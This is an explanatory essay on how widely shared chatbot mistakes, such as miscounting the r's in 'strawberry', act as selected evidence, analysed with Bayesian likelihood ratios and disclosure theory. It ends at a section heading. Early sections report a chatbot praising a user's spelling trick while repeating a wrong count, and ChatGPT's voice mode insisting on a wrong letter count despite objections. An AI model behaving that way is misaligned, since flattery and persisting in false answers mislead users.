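# Viral AI Failures as Selected Evidence

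## What is a viral AI failure, and how does it come to be seen?

In August 2024, screenshots spread on social media in which OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, said that the word "strawberry" has two r's instead of three. *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024), a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, includes an exchange in which a journalist spelled the word out for the chatbot, r by r. The chatbot complimented the clever trick and repeated the wrong number. One person quoted in the post described the strawberry image as the screenshot to show everyone who is "using AI for anything".

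A viral AI failure is a mistake by an AI model that spreads widely because the task looks trivial to people. The best-known case is miscounting the r's in "strawberry". In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the automatic summaries it had just put above its search results, recommended eating a rock a day and using non-toxic glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Skeptics share such failures as evidence that the models are much weaker than their makers admit. The makers, in turn, publish chosen demonstrations of what their models do well. Both appeared in one thread on April 28, 2026, when ChatGPT's official account on X announced that the chatbot could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry" and users replied with "cranberry", which also has three. ChatGPT told one user that "cranberry" has one. When TechRadar tried it for *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple "how many 'r's in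 strawberry" test* (2026), the answer was two.

Nobody in that thread had to lie. The company's example and the users' examples were both filtered evidence, meaning true evidence selected by a person or process that favours one conclusion. How strongly such evidence supports a conclusion depends on how it was selected, and that in turn depends on how chatbots produce answers.

### From prompt to answer

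ChatGPT and its rivals run on large language models, neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given a prompt, which is the text a user enters, the model builds an answer by adding one predicted piece after another. These pieces, called tokens, are whole words or fragments of words, and the software turns them into numbers before the network processes them. One common scheme cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the network receives three numbers that don't show the letters in each fragment. A model can learn spellings from its training text, but its input contains no letters to count. Martínez, Reviriego and colleagues (2025), who investigated whether ChatGPT can learn to count letters, list letter counting among the simple tasks that language models struggle with despite their other abilities.

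Tokens explain why letter counting is hard for these models in general, but not why a model miscounts the letters in one word and not in a similar one. A reader of the strawberry post reported that ChatGPT got "raspberry" and "loganberry" right.

Chance also affects the answer. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, which is called run-to-run variation. In September 2024 another Language Log reader put the strawberry question to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which at the time offered alternative drafts of each answer. The main answer was two, but one of the drafts had the correct answer, three. When the reader asked again, every draft had two.

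A single screenshot records only one of the answers a system might have given to a prompt. Rerunning the prompt later doesn't fully settle how likely that answer was, because the company may have changed something in between. Language Log's *AI Overview jokes* (2025) followed one Google query, for chemical elements whose names end in -um but not -ium, and found that the answer changed from one attempt to the next. At one point Google named aluminum as the only such element, though platinum and tantalum also qualify. The post called these results "a moving target" and allowed for both randomness and behind-the-scenes repairs as causes. An outsider usually can't tell which of the two changed the answer.

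The answer also depends heavily on whether the model is in reasoning mode, where it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. To count letters, it can list them one at a time, so that each becomes a separate item to tally. In the developer forum thread *How many rs in strawberrry*, a participant tried the misspelled word, which has four r's, on several models. The reasoning models got it right at the first attempt and the others didn't. This was one person's informal test, but it illustrates why a screenshot that doesn't show the setting is hard to interpret.

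The setting is often invisible, since one product name can cover several models. Routing means sending each question to one of several models, usually according to how hard it looks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the technical document for a model released in August 2025, describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picks between them using cues such as the question's complexity or an explicit request to think hard. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, OpenAI later withdrew the router for free users and subscribers to its $5 plan, and gave them its fastest and cheapest model by default. Accounts still differed in early December 2026, when OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* listed one model for free accounts and a menu of stronger ones for paying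 customers. ChatGPT may move paying customers to another model once they reach a usage limit.

A clip from September 2026 shows how easily a viral failure can mislead. A video maker who posts as Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's there are in "seventeen". It answered three, spelled the word correctly with all four, and stuck to three despite repeated objections. It had also told him that it ran on GPT-6, a far stronger model than those of 2024. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) reports an OpenAI employee's reply that voice mode was running an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass a question on to a stronger one but hadn't in this case. Husk asked why his objections hadn't triggered the handover, and the employee conceded the point. The clip is close to worthless as evidence about GPT-6, but it is reasonable evidence about what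 someone who talks to ChatGPT aloud may get. Landymore complains that few users can know the difference.

### How the selection happens

Between a wrong answer and the people who eventually laugh at it lie several steps, and something drops out at each.

A viral failure starts with the choice of question. People test every new model on puzzles that earlier models got wrong, as Analytics India Magazine observed of the strawberry question and of "Which one is bigger – 9.9 or 9.11?". Such puzzles are a poor sample of what people normally ask chatbots. Google made a similar complaint in *AI Overviews*, its account of the rocks and glue episode. It said it had seen "nonsensical new searches, seemingly aimed at producing erroneous results", and that practically no one had searched for how many rocks to eat before the screenshots went viral. Google has an interest in this explanation, but it pointed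 readers to Google Trends, its public record of search interest, where they could check.

People then try several things, and some do this professionally. Sandlin (2026), in *ChatGPT failures make for truly hilarious content*, recommends the videos of Husk, who has asked three voice assistants to count to a hundred together and ChatGPT to translate simple words into Spanish. Sandlin finds the videos funnier the worse the answers are, and notes that the answers seem to get worse the longer Husk keeps talking. A video in which the assistants counted to a hundred correctly would attract few viewers. Most people do this more casually. They ask about the words strawberry, raspberry and loganberry, and remember the one the AI got wrong.

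People usually don't share an AI's correct answers, but they may post a screenshot of a wrong one. The screenshot doesn't show how many prompts one person or a whole crowd ran before this example turned up. It usually leaves out the model, the setting and the earlier part of the conversation too.

Some viral screenshots are forged. Google said that many of the AI Overview screenshots were fake, including some with dangerous advice about smoking in pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars. *Google's AI search setback*, in the technology newsletter Platformer, agrees that many of the most viral images were fake, but its writer also confirmed first-hand that the rocks answer was real. Correcting for selection doesn't help with a forgery, because the model never gave the answer. Readers can check a screenshot by running the query themselves, as Google suggested. But failing to reproduce an answer doesn't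 prove that it was forged, because answers vary from run to run and Google was removing the bad ones at the time.

Readers then select further by choosing which failures to share. A commenter in the forum thread *Google scrambles to manually remove weird AI answers in search* pointed out that poor search results are nothing new, but that AI made them entertaining. People reshare the funny ones, which leads others to look for more, and the process repeats.

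Journalists come last in this process and report what has already spread. The BBC was unusually open about this in *Glue pizza and eat rocks* (2024), admitting that nobody knew how many searches AI Overviews had got right, because correct answers are "less funny to share on social media". Other outlets add their own selection. Bored Panda's *57 Times AI Was Confidently Wrong In The Funniest Way Possible* (2026) draws on the Reddit forum r/stupidAI, whose members post only the most embarrassing things they have found.

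Viral failures can give a slanted picture of a chatbot even when no one involved holds a grudge against AI. The person who asks the question is curious or wants a laugh, the people who share the answer want to amuse their friends, and the reporter has a true story. Suppose a chatbot answers an easy question correctly 999 times in 1,000, and a million people ask it. A thousand of them get a wrong answer, the best few dozen of those answers circulate, and the 999,000 correct answers go unshared. The public could see the same few dozen screenshots from a chatbot that is wrong half the time.

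Google's own figures have the same gap. The company reported that AI Overviews broke its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries, which would still allow up to about 140 violations per billion queries. But those policies concern harmful or obscene material, and an answer can be absurdly wrong without breaking them. On accuracy, Google said only that AI Overviews were "on par with" an older search feature. It gave no error rate, so the public could see individual mistakes but not how common they were.

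### Why these mistakes travel

Models make many kinds of error, but only some become famous. *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry* (Sarkar, 2025) gives the fullest account of which ones do and why. It attributes their appeal to answers that are funny and memorable, and to failures that are obvious and can often be described in a single sentence. For example, anyone who can spell can check a model's count of the Rs in "strawberry" within seconds. A subtle mistake in a tax calculation has none of these qualities, even if it costs the person who relies on it more.

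In Sarkar's view, the humour depends on the contrast between the impressive things these systems do and the simple question they get wrong. It follows that a model's reputation is part of the joke, and that people would not share the same mistake if it came from a system they expected to fail.

Sarkar's central claim is that people who type in the rocks question already know not to eat rocks and want a ridiculous answer to talk about. A sensible answer would disappoint them, so Sarkar calls the ridiculous one "discursively correct" even though it is superficially wrong. This can happen privately, when one person hopes for a silly reply, and publicly, when a query becomes so well known that anyone who enters it is assumed to be joining in the fun. Sarkar also describes what people gain from it, from party anecdotes to clicks for media outlets, and some have built careers on the oddities of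 AI output.

Sarkar bases this on posts and articles collected in 2024, and the essay includes no survey of why people asked. Sarkar's estimate that "probably zero" of those who repeated the famous queries needed the information is only a guess, though a plausible one. The essay also urges researchers to stop presenting such answers as examples of failure, partly because they crowd out cases of real harm and partly because more systematic methods exist, such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its faults. The worry about crowding out seems fair. But ChatGPT miscounted the r's whether or not the user was joking, so a person's motive for asking doesn't change what we can learn about the model from the answer.

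Sarkar's account also supports the skeptics on one point. For a query to become a shared pastime, the answer has to be reliably wrong, or people who try it at home will have nothing to laugh at. A single screenshot may show a rare accident, but when thousands of strangers try a prompt and get the same result, they have informally tested it. The strawberry question was one of these prompts for a while. Language Log's *The cosmic jam from whence it came* reports that ChatGPT still answered "two" in late September 2024, a month after the first wave of posts.

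Selection therefore doesn't make viral failures worthless, but three questions remain. The first is how much to correct for the way an example reached the public, given that the number of tries is usually unknown. The second is whether the failures persist in the next model. The third is whether people, who are used to discounting what a company shows them about its own product, also discount a screenshot picked by a critic.

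## How much should a selected failure change a belief?

Suppose a new chatbot is either strong or weak, and a user considers the two equally likely. A strong chatbot gets 0.1% of easy questions wrong, and a weak one gets 5% wrong. The user picks an easy question at random, asks it once and gets a wrong answer. That mistake is 50 times as probable if the chatbot is weak.

This factor of 50 is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. In *How to sort evidence from B.S.*, Greenberg and Travis M. recommend asking for this ratio directly. People usually ask only whether an observation fits their hypothesis, but if it fits a rival hypothesis equally well, it isn't evidence for either over the other.

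Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence should change a belief, is simplest when it is written in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Here the odds on "weak" start at 1 to 1 and end at 50 to 1, a probability of 50/51, or 98%. Someone who began with odds of 10 to 1 against "weak" would end at 5 to 1 in favour, or 83%. The two people still disagree about the probability of "weak", but they can agree on the likelihood ratio, so it is the natural measure of how strong a piece of evidence is.

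The 98% figure applies because our tester picked the question blindly, asked it once and would have reported the answer whether it was right or wrong. People who post viral failures usually do none of this.

### The seller who never lies

Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* (2007) describes a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. In the sequel, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, the arguer may make only true statements but doesn't have to tell the buyer everything. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp and that boxes with diamonds bear blue stamps more often than empty ones do. If the buyer multiplied the odds of a diamond by the likelihood ratio of each such fact, an arguer with enough kinds of sign to choose from could keep raising those odds by finding another that favoured a sale.

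Yudkowsky's solution is to update on the event that a speaker with a certain way of choosing what to report said this, not just on the reported fact. He gives the example of a coin that is equally likely to be one that lands heads two times in three or one that lands heads one time in three. He flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. He says a listener's confidence that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything, because it depends on how he chose which flips to report. If he had decided beforehand to report those three flips, each head doubles the odds and the listener should be 89% confident. If he reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and confidence falls to 6%. If he names three heads whenever he has at least three and leaves out the other flips, such a report is nearly certain from a coin that favours heads but also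 has a 70% chance from one that favours tails, so confidence rises only from 50% to 59%.

The Monty Hall problem, a puzzle based on a game show, has the same structure. A contestant picks the first of three doors, one of which hides money, and the host opens the second to reveal an empty room. The contestant sees the same empty room whatever rule the host follows, but the value of switching to the third door depends on the rule. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant didn't pick, switching doubles the chance of winning. If the host opens the second door whatever is behind it, switching makes no difference. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, switching always loses.

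For a viral failure, then, the event to weigh is "someone showed me this mistake" rather than "this mistake happened". Yudkowsky also warns against the opposite error of using selection as an excuse to ignore unwelcome evidence. A blue stamp or a miscounted word is still evidence, but selection changes its likelihood ratio, which can be calculated.

### Counting the tries

Let f be the probability that a model gets an easy question wrong on a single try. It gets n independent tries all right with probability (1 − f)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n. If people post a failure whenever they find one, this is also the chance that the public sees one after n tries. The table uses the strong model (f = 0.001) and the weak one (f = 0.05), starting from even odds.

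| Number of tries (n) | Chance of a failure, weak model | Chance of a failure, strong model | Likelihood ratio for "weak" | Resulting belief in "weak" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% | 50 | 98% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 9.5% | about 10 | 91% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 63% | about 1.6 | 61% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | almost exactly 1 | 50% |

The same screenshot should move a neutral observer from 50% to 98% if it records a single try, and hardly at all if it was picked from 10,000 tries. The weak model is almost certain to have failed by the hundredth try. Further tries only give the strong model more chances to fail too, which makes the screenshot weaker evidence. As a rule of thumb, most of its value is gone once the number of tries reaches 1/f for the strong model, here 1,000. Users of a popular chatbot pass that number very quickly.

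Searching for failures can be a good way to test a model, because a search of moderate and known length gives an observer far more information than a single random question. Suppose the observer hears the result whether or not the search finds a failure, and guesses that the model is weak if it does and strong if it doesn't. With one try, the observer is right 52% of the time, because even the weak model usually passes. Accuracy rises to 95% with 100 tries, then falls to 68% with 1,000 and 50% with 10,000.

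*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) finds a similar pattern in a more general setting. It compares an evaluator who sees one random measurement with an evaluator who sees the highest of several and knows that it is the highest. Which of them decides better depends on how the measurement errors are distributed. If the errors follow the bell curve, the selected measurement is more informative, because the highest of several readings varies less from one set of readings to the next than a single reading does. If they follow an exponential distribution, which has a long tail of large errors, the selected measurement is less informative, though selection does the most harm when the audience doesn't know about it.

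Developers' demonstrations need the same correction. Suppose a company releases a video of its model completing a hard task, which a strong model would complete on half its tries and a weak one on 2%. If the company tried once, the likelihood ratio is 25 to 1 in favour of a strong model, which raises a 50% belief that the model is strong to 96%. If the video shows the best of ten tries, the ratio is about 5.5 to 1 and the belief rises to 85%. With 100 tries, a weak model has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, so the ratio is about 1.15 to 1 and the belief rises to only 54%. The video still proves that the model can do the task at least occasionally, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a customer should expect it to succeed.

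### When nobody finds a failure

The same arithmetic applies to searches that find no failures. A strong model has a 90% chance of getting through 100 tries without failing, and a weak one has a 0.6% chance. Finding no failures favours "strong" by about 153 to 1 and cuts the belief in "weak" from 50% to under 1%. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), a paper on how people should read favourable and unfavourable information, uses the same kind of case to define good news. When nobody knows how often a system fails, a period without failure is good news about it.

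Before the search begins, an observer with even odds should expect about a 54% chance of a failure turning up, which would raise the belief in "weak" to 91%. There is a 46% chance of a clean record, which would lower that belief to under 1%. The average of these two possible beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 50%, the same as the starting belief.

Whatever the numbers, the belief one expects to hold after seeing the evidence must equal the belief one holds now. Yudkowsky named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. His example of people breaking it comes from Friedrich Spee, a seventeenth-century confessor to many women accused of witchcraft. People took an accused woman's flight as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had prevented her from leaving. Spee could see both arguments because he saw many cases, whereas anyone who followed a single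 trial saw only one.

LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that a large chance of weak evidence in one direction must be balanced by a small chance of strong evidence in the other. With 1,000 tries, there is an 82% chance of finding a failure, which raises the belief in "weak" by 11 points, and an 18% chance of finding none, which lowers it almost to zero. So the more people search for failures, the less finding one should change the belief and the more finding none should change it.

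Suppose someone expects AI to reach a milestone in ten years if today's model is strong and in twenty if it is weak, and thinks the two are equally likely. Their average forecast is fifteen years. If 1,000 people then try the model and one of them finds a silly mistake, the forecast should rise to a little over sixteen years. If nobody finds one, it should drop to ten. With 10,000 people trying, finding a mistake should add only about an hour to the forecast. Anyone who lengthens their timeline when a silly mistake turns up must also be ready to shorten it, usually by much more, if none does. People who add a year after every release because somebody found a silly mistake, without ever considering what they would do if nobody had, are reasoning like Spee's witch-hunters.

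People rarely post about a model working correctly, but a lack of new failures is still noticeable when many people use the model. If a widely used model had been out for two months and the people who hunt for its mistakes were still sharing old ones, that would be evidence that new ones are hard to find.

### Easy prompts and contrived ones

So far every failure has counted the same, but an observer can usually also see the prompt, which is informative. "How many r's are in strawberry?" is short, uses an everyday word and contains no trap. Another failure may occur only after a paragraph of misleading detail, a made-up word and a second message in which the user insists on the wrong answer.

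Suppose a critic keeps asking easy questions until the model gets one wrong, and truthfully reports how many it took. A failure on the first question favours "weak" by 50 to 1. Each correct answer before the failure reduces that ratio by about 5%, because the weak model was less likely to get that far. A first failure on the 79th question or later therefore favours "strong". On the 150th question, it favours "strong" by about 36 to 1, even though the only answer the critic shows is wrong.

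Critics rarely give such counts, but the kind of example they choose can substitute for them. Suppose a critic tries 100 plain questions and 100 contrived ones, then posts the most embarrassing failure. Both models fail some of the contrived questions, so the critic always has something to post. A failure on a plain question would be more embarrassing, so if the critic posts a contrived one, the model must have answered all the plain questions correctly. Statisticians call such unseen results censored data, because the observer knows a limit on their values but not the values themselves. The contrived example therefore favours "strong" by the same 153 to 1 as a report of 100 plain questions without a mistake.

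The economist Bryan Caplan made the general argument in a 2019 Econlib post. When an able advocate sends an article supporting a claim, he wrote, the reader should ask whether the evidence is stronger or weaker than expected, and believe the claim less if it is weaker. Caplan also applies this to silence, since an advocate who stops sending links may have run out of good ones.

Readers objected in the comments. Kevin Jackson pointed out that on this view a brilliant friend would persuade less than a fool who forwarded the same link. For viral failures, the person who forwards a screenshot matters much less than whoever searched for it. A weak example is informative if a diligent critic picked it as the best available.

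Peter Gerdes made a more damaging point, that people on social media almost never present the best case for their views because they post to impress their own side. Many viral failures began as jokes, so a feeble example may have been posted only because it was funny. In the calculation above, if there is an even chance that the critic never tried the plain questions, the contrived failure favours "strong" by only about 1.9 to 1, instead of 153 to 1. Caplan's inference works for a skeptic who has publicly set out to prove a model incompetent and has had months to do so, but it is very weak when the example is a stranger's joke.

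Gerdes also noted that evidence weaker than expected for its kind can still support a claim if the reader expected no evidence at all. For example, an observer who was sure that a model with a very good reputation never slips on short questions should lower their opinion of it after one mediocre example of a slip, because they expected none.

### Reading silence

Milgrom's 1981 paper is one of the starting points of disclosure theory, the economic study of selective reporting. In his model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He can report or conceal each one but can't falsify any, perhaps because the law forbids it or the buyer can check. The buyer knows that the salesman wants to sell as much as possible.

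Milgrom proved that, in equilibrium, the salesman hides nothing that matters to the buyer, even if it is unfavorable. A buyer who notices that information is missing assumes the worst about it, which Milgrom calls extreme skepticism. A salesman with excellent data therefore reveals it so that buyers don't mistake him for one with bad data. Those who stay silent then have worse data on average, so the best of them also gains by revealing his. This continues until only the salesman with the worst data has nothing to gain by revealing it.

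Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data, which is closer to the position of someone scrolling through screenshots. The salesman reports his most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown, the same reading of censored data as in the case of the contrived question. Applied to a critic who posts four bad answers, this reasoning implies that the critic's other results were no more embarrassing than the mildest of the four.

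Extreme skepticism towards the companies is reasonable. If Google had an error rate and left it out of its account of the rocks and glue episode, Milgrom's buyer would conclude that the rate was unflattering. But this inference requires the buyer to know that the data exist. Milgrom assumed that the buyer can detect when the seller is holding something back, and he left open the case where nobody can verify how many pieces of data there are. Viral failures usually fall into this case, because a critic who ran only five prompts has no easy way to prove it.

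An audience might hope that critics and companies will expose each other's omissions. Courts rely on this idea, and Yudkowsky thinks two clever arguers on opposite sides are almost as useful as one curious inquirer, at least when the question has only two answers. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) found that competition between such parties may be unnecessary if the decision-maker understands their motives and knows which facts are relevant, because the decision-maker can be skeptical about anything they leave out. If the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed, competition isn't generally enough to bring out the truth. It helps most when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because then one of them gains from revealing the truth, whatever it is.

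Critics and AI companies do have opposed interests. A company would want people to know if its model failed on only one easy question in 1,000, and critics would want people to know if it failed on one in 20. But both tend to argue with examples. A screenshot can't refute a demonstration, since the same model could easily have produced both, and exchanging a hundred of each would still leave the failure rate unknown. Competition would work much better if the two sides exchanged failure rates. The theory also assumes that the person deciding hears from both sides, but someone whose feed contains only AI blunders hears from one. Experiments are needed to find out whether people in that position make any allowance for selection.

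### When the number of tries is unknown

Nobody knows the number of tries, but an observer can still use a range. If the number is anywhere from 100 to 10,000, the likelihood ratio for "weak" is between about 10 and 1, which rules out the factor of 50 that a naive reader would apply.

Suppose 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tries are equally likely. Averaged over the three cases, the chance of seeing a failure is nearly 100% for the weak model and 58% for the strong one. Dividing the first average by the second gives a single likelihood ratio of 1.7, which raises the belief in "weak" from 50% to 63%. Averaging the three separate likelihood ratios gives about 4.3, which is wrong because it ignores that, if the model is strong, a failure probably surfaced because many people were looking.

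The number of tries may also depend on how good the model is. *Strategic Costly Sample Selection* (Lauermann and Wolinsky, 2025) studies a sender who pays for each draw and shows the receiver only the best one, without revealing how many there were. When draws are cheap, a sender who knows that their claim is false has reason to draw more, to match what a sender with a true claim would find. A critic who claims that a model is weak is in this position when the model is strong. If critics stop after 100 tries with a weak model but continue to 5,000 with a strong one, the failure they post has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1.

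In work still in progress, Lauermann and Wolinsky nevertheless find that the report usually remains partly informative, because searching takes resources and the sender eventually stops. They also show that a sender who doesn't know the facts gains nothing on average by searching, because the receiver allows for the search and the receiver's beliefs must average out to where they began. This holds for receivers who reason correctly, but critics and marketing departments may well expect their audiences not to.

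Another objection is that the tries aren't independent, because many people ask the same question, such as the one about "strawberry". If a thousand people ask only 20 different questions, and the model always gives the same answer to the same question, the effective number of tries is 20. The likelihood ratio for "weak" is then about 32, not the 1.6 that applies to 1,000 independent tries. Overlap between tries therefore makes a failure stronger evidence that the model is weak.

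However, the crowd prefers puzzles that earlier models got wrong, and some of these, such as letter counting, are hard for language models in general. If a strong model gets such a question wrong 30% of the time and a weak one 50%, a failure is at most 1.7 times as likely to come from the weak model, however few people tried. These effects work in opposite directions, and which is larger depends on the question.

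Abram Demski, a researcher who works on the theory of rational agents, raises a deeper problem with the Bayesian treatment of filtered evidence. To update on "someone showed me this", a listener has to reason about the procedure that chose the fact. Demski argues that this can be extremely hard to compute even when the procedure is simple. On social media, thousands of people and several recommendation algorithms determine which mistakes spread, a process too complex for anyone to write down in full.

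An observer can put an upper limit on the answer without knowing the number of tries or how people chose what to share. The likelihood ratio for "weak" is the chance of seeing such a screenshot if the model is weak, divided by the chance of seeing it if the model is strong. The first chance can't exceed 100%, so the observer only has to estimate the second. If a strong model would have produced an equally embarrassing screenshot at least half the time, this one can't favour "weak" by more than 2 to 1, and it can't move an observer who started at 50% beyond 67%.

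## Which claims can a single failure refute?

People who share a chatbot's wrong answer are usually replying to a claim, but they often leave out what it was. Someone who posts a miscount of the letters in "strawberry" could be replying to any of five claims: that the model never makes such mistakes, that it is reliable enough for a particular job, that it can count letters at all, that it reasons as people do, or that the methods behind it can lead to general intelligence, meaning an AI with the full range of human mental abilities. One wrong answer refutes the first claim. It bears on the other four only when combined with a failure rate or a further argument.

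### Never, and rarely enough

One real example refutes a claim that a model never makes a certain mistake, even if it took a million tries to find, because no amount of searching can find a mistake that the model never makes. A reader only has to check that nobody forged the answer, that it came from the model in question, and that the prompt falls within the claim. For example, the replies showing ChatGPT miscounting the r's in "cranberry" refuted the idea that it now always counted letters correctly, but not its announcement that it could count the r's in "strawberry".

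Customers care more about whether a model fails rarely enough for the job. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that an error rate of one in 1,000 would be excellent on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models. The same rate makes failure almost certain in a task with thousands of steps that must all be right.

A single failure can refute a reliability claim if the claim is strict and few cases were checked to find the failure. Suppose a supplier says its model misreads at most one invoice in ten million, and a customer finds a misread one among the first thousand. If the supplier were right, the chance of that would be at most one in 10,000, so the customer can reject the claim. If a crowd had sent in fifty million invoices, one misread invoice would not refute the claim, which allows for about five. The failure also has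 to come from the task the claim covers. Miscounting the letters in "strawberry" is little evidence that a model misreads invoices unless the same weakness causes both kinds of error.

### What a success shows about capability

A capability is something a model can do under at least some conditions, so one genuine success shows that it exists. A failure shows only that one attempt went wrong, with one prompt, one setting and one limit on the length of the answer. For reliability, a failure is more informative than a success. With the strong and weak chatbots compared earlier, a wrong answer to one random question favours "weak" by 50 to 1, but a right answer favours "strong" by only about 1.05 to 1.

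The success has to be genuine, though, because a model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question or repeat a solution from its training data. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made 97 well-known puzzles trivial with small edits. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The chameleons can never all become the same colour. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all of them end up maroon. Leading models did well on the hard originals and poorly on the easy versions, often because they reused the reasoning that the original required.

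When the researchers retold easy versions of the puzzle with football fans instead of chameleons, every model did better. So the models could do at least some of the easy reasoning, but their memory of the famous puzzle had interfered. Someone who saw only their answers to the original would have overrated them, while the edited chameleon versions alone would have suggested that they lacked an ability they had.

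Psychologists have long faced this problem with babies and animals. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies to AI a distinction from linguistics between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does when tested). A native English speaker who says "swimmed" still knows the verb. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats unsupported. They seem to know about gravity but lack control of their hands.

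Firestone's examples of misleading machine failures come from image recognition. Some networks confidently labelled patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, but they had to pick from a fixed list of labels and couldn't answer "some black and white bars". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, people agreed with the network more often than chance. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* extends the point to language models, citing work by Hu and Frank in which incidental demands of a task hid what a model could do.

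A defender could use this reasoning to excuse any failure. Firestone's safeguard is to remove the suspected obstacle and test again. A failure that persists after a fair attempt to explain it away is good evidence against the capability. For example, some researchers thought that chimpanzees might lack only the vocal tract for speech, so they taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it much safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language. In another case, nine image networks trained to judge whether two shapes were the same performed at or near chance, and Firestone could find no quirk of the test that explained the failure.

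### Failures as probes

In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) published an exchange in which the psychologist Steven Pinker separated two questions: whether people think and speak the way GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, does, and whether enlarging such models is the way to build better AI. On the first question, he regarded the blunders that Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis drew out of GPT-3 as "scientific probing of an empirical hypothesis".

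For that purpose, searching for failures is the right method. If human language worked like GPT-3, the two should behave alike in every case, so a researcher should look where they seem most likely to differ. The number of tries matters much less here, because the researcher isn't estimating how often the model fails.

A model's mistake counts against humanlike reasoning only if people given the same question in a comparable way would rarely make it. People make silly mistakes too, and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence. Besides citing blunders, Pinker noted that GPT-3 learned from half a trillion words, equivalent to about 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children get pretty good at language after three years.

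A stronger probe varies a question without making it harder. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, used a problem of one or two lines: Alice has N brothers and M sisters, so how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They gave GPT-4 four versions that differed only in the numbers, 60 times each. It was almost always wrong on one version and almost always right on another.

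A screenshot of either version would have misled readers. Together, the results show that GPT-4 wasn't applying one method to all four, the way a person who understood the family would. Models correctly answered every version of simpler questions about the same families, such as how many siblings Alice has, so trouble with reading or addition is an unlikely cause. Models with a reasoning mode, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did clearly better, but their accuracy still swung between versions of Alice-type problems.

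These swings are the best argument for taking hand-picked failures seriously. Benchmark questions leak into training data, and developers tune their models to score well on them, so a high score may reflect familiarity with the questions. A new question designed to trip the model up is less likely to be familiar. Nezhurina and colleagues found that some models with high benchmark scores got almost every Alice problem wrong, and they attribute part of the gap to leaked test questions. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on Alice problems, and its results went from zero to strong.

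This is a good reason to distrust a high score, but it doesn't make the trick question a fair sample. Someone who knows that a model scored 90% on a benchmark and failed the Alice problem still doesn't know how often it will fail at ordinary work.

### Bowman on underclaiming

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argued that language AI researchers, reacting to hype, had begun to describe the technology as weaker than it was. He objected that they often took real failures, from old or weak models or from tests built to produce them, and presented them as facts about the whole field.

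Bowman's main example was a 2017 study by Jia and Liang, who fooled reading-comprehension systems by adding text that didn't fool people. On the harder of their two tests, the best system of the time scored 39 out of 100. By 2019 another system had scored 69, which cut the shortfall in half. A 2020 paper nevertheless cited the study as evidence about "current deep learning systems". Bowman also looked at ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed language models. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT, a Google model from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa got 96% right.

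Any model that ever makes a mistake will score zero on a test made up only of questions it got wrong. A careful person could also score zero on a test built this way, because many language questions call for judgment and the person's answers will sometimes differ from the majority's. Bowman concluded that absolute scores on tests built from some model's mistakes are meaningless as measures of what a model can do.

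Bowman named two harms of underclaiming. A company that sees its system working well has little reason to trust researchers who say the system understands nothing, and may ignore their accurate warnings that it is biased, for example in screening job applicants. Underclaiming also leaves people unprepared for stronger systems, whose effects Bowman thought could be catastrophic. He proposed that anyone reporting a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. He deliberately proposed no such rule for successes, because developers try to keep successes in the next model and remove failures.

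Bowman's examples are now old, but the time lag he complained about persists. Nezhurina and colleagues published in January 2026, but the version of GPT-4 in their leading example dates from June 2023, and the reasoning models they name are from early 2025 or before. Their results are strong evidence about those models, but they write about "current" ones, a word that readers following Bowman's rule would check first.

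### Apple's puzzles

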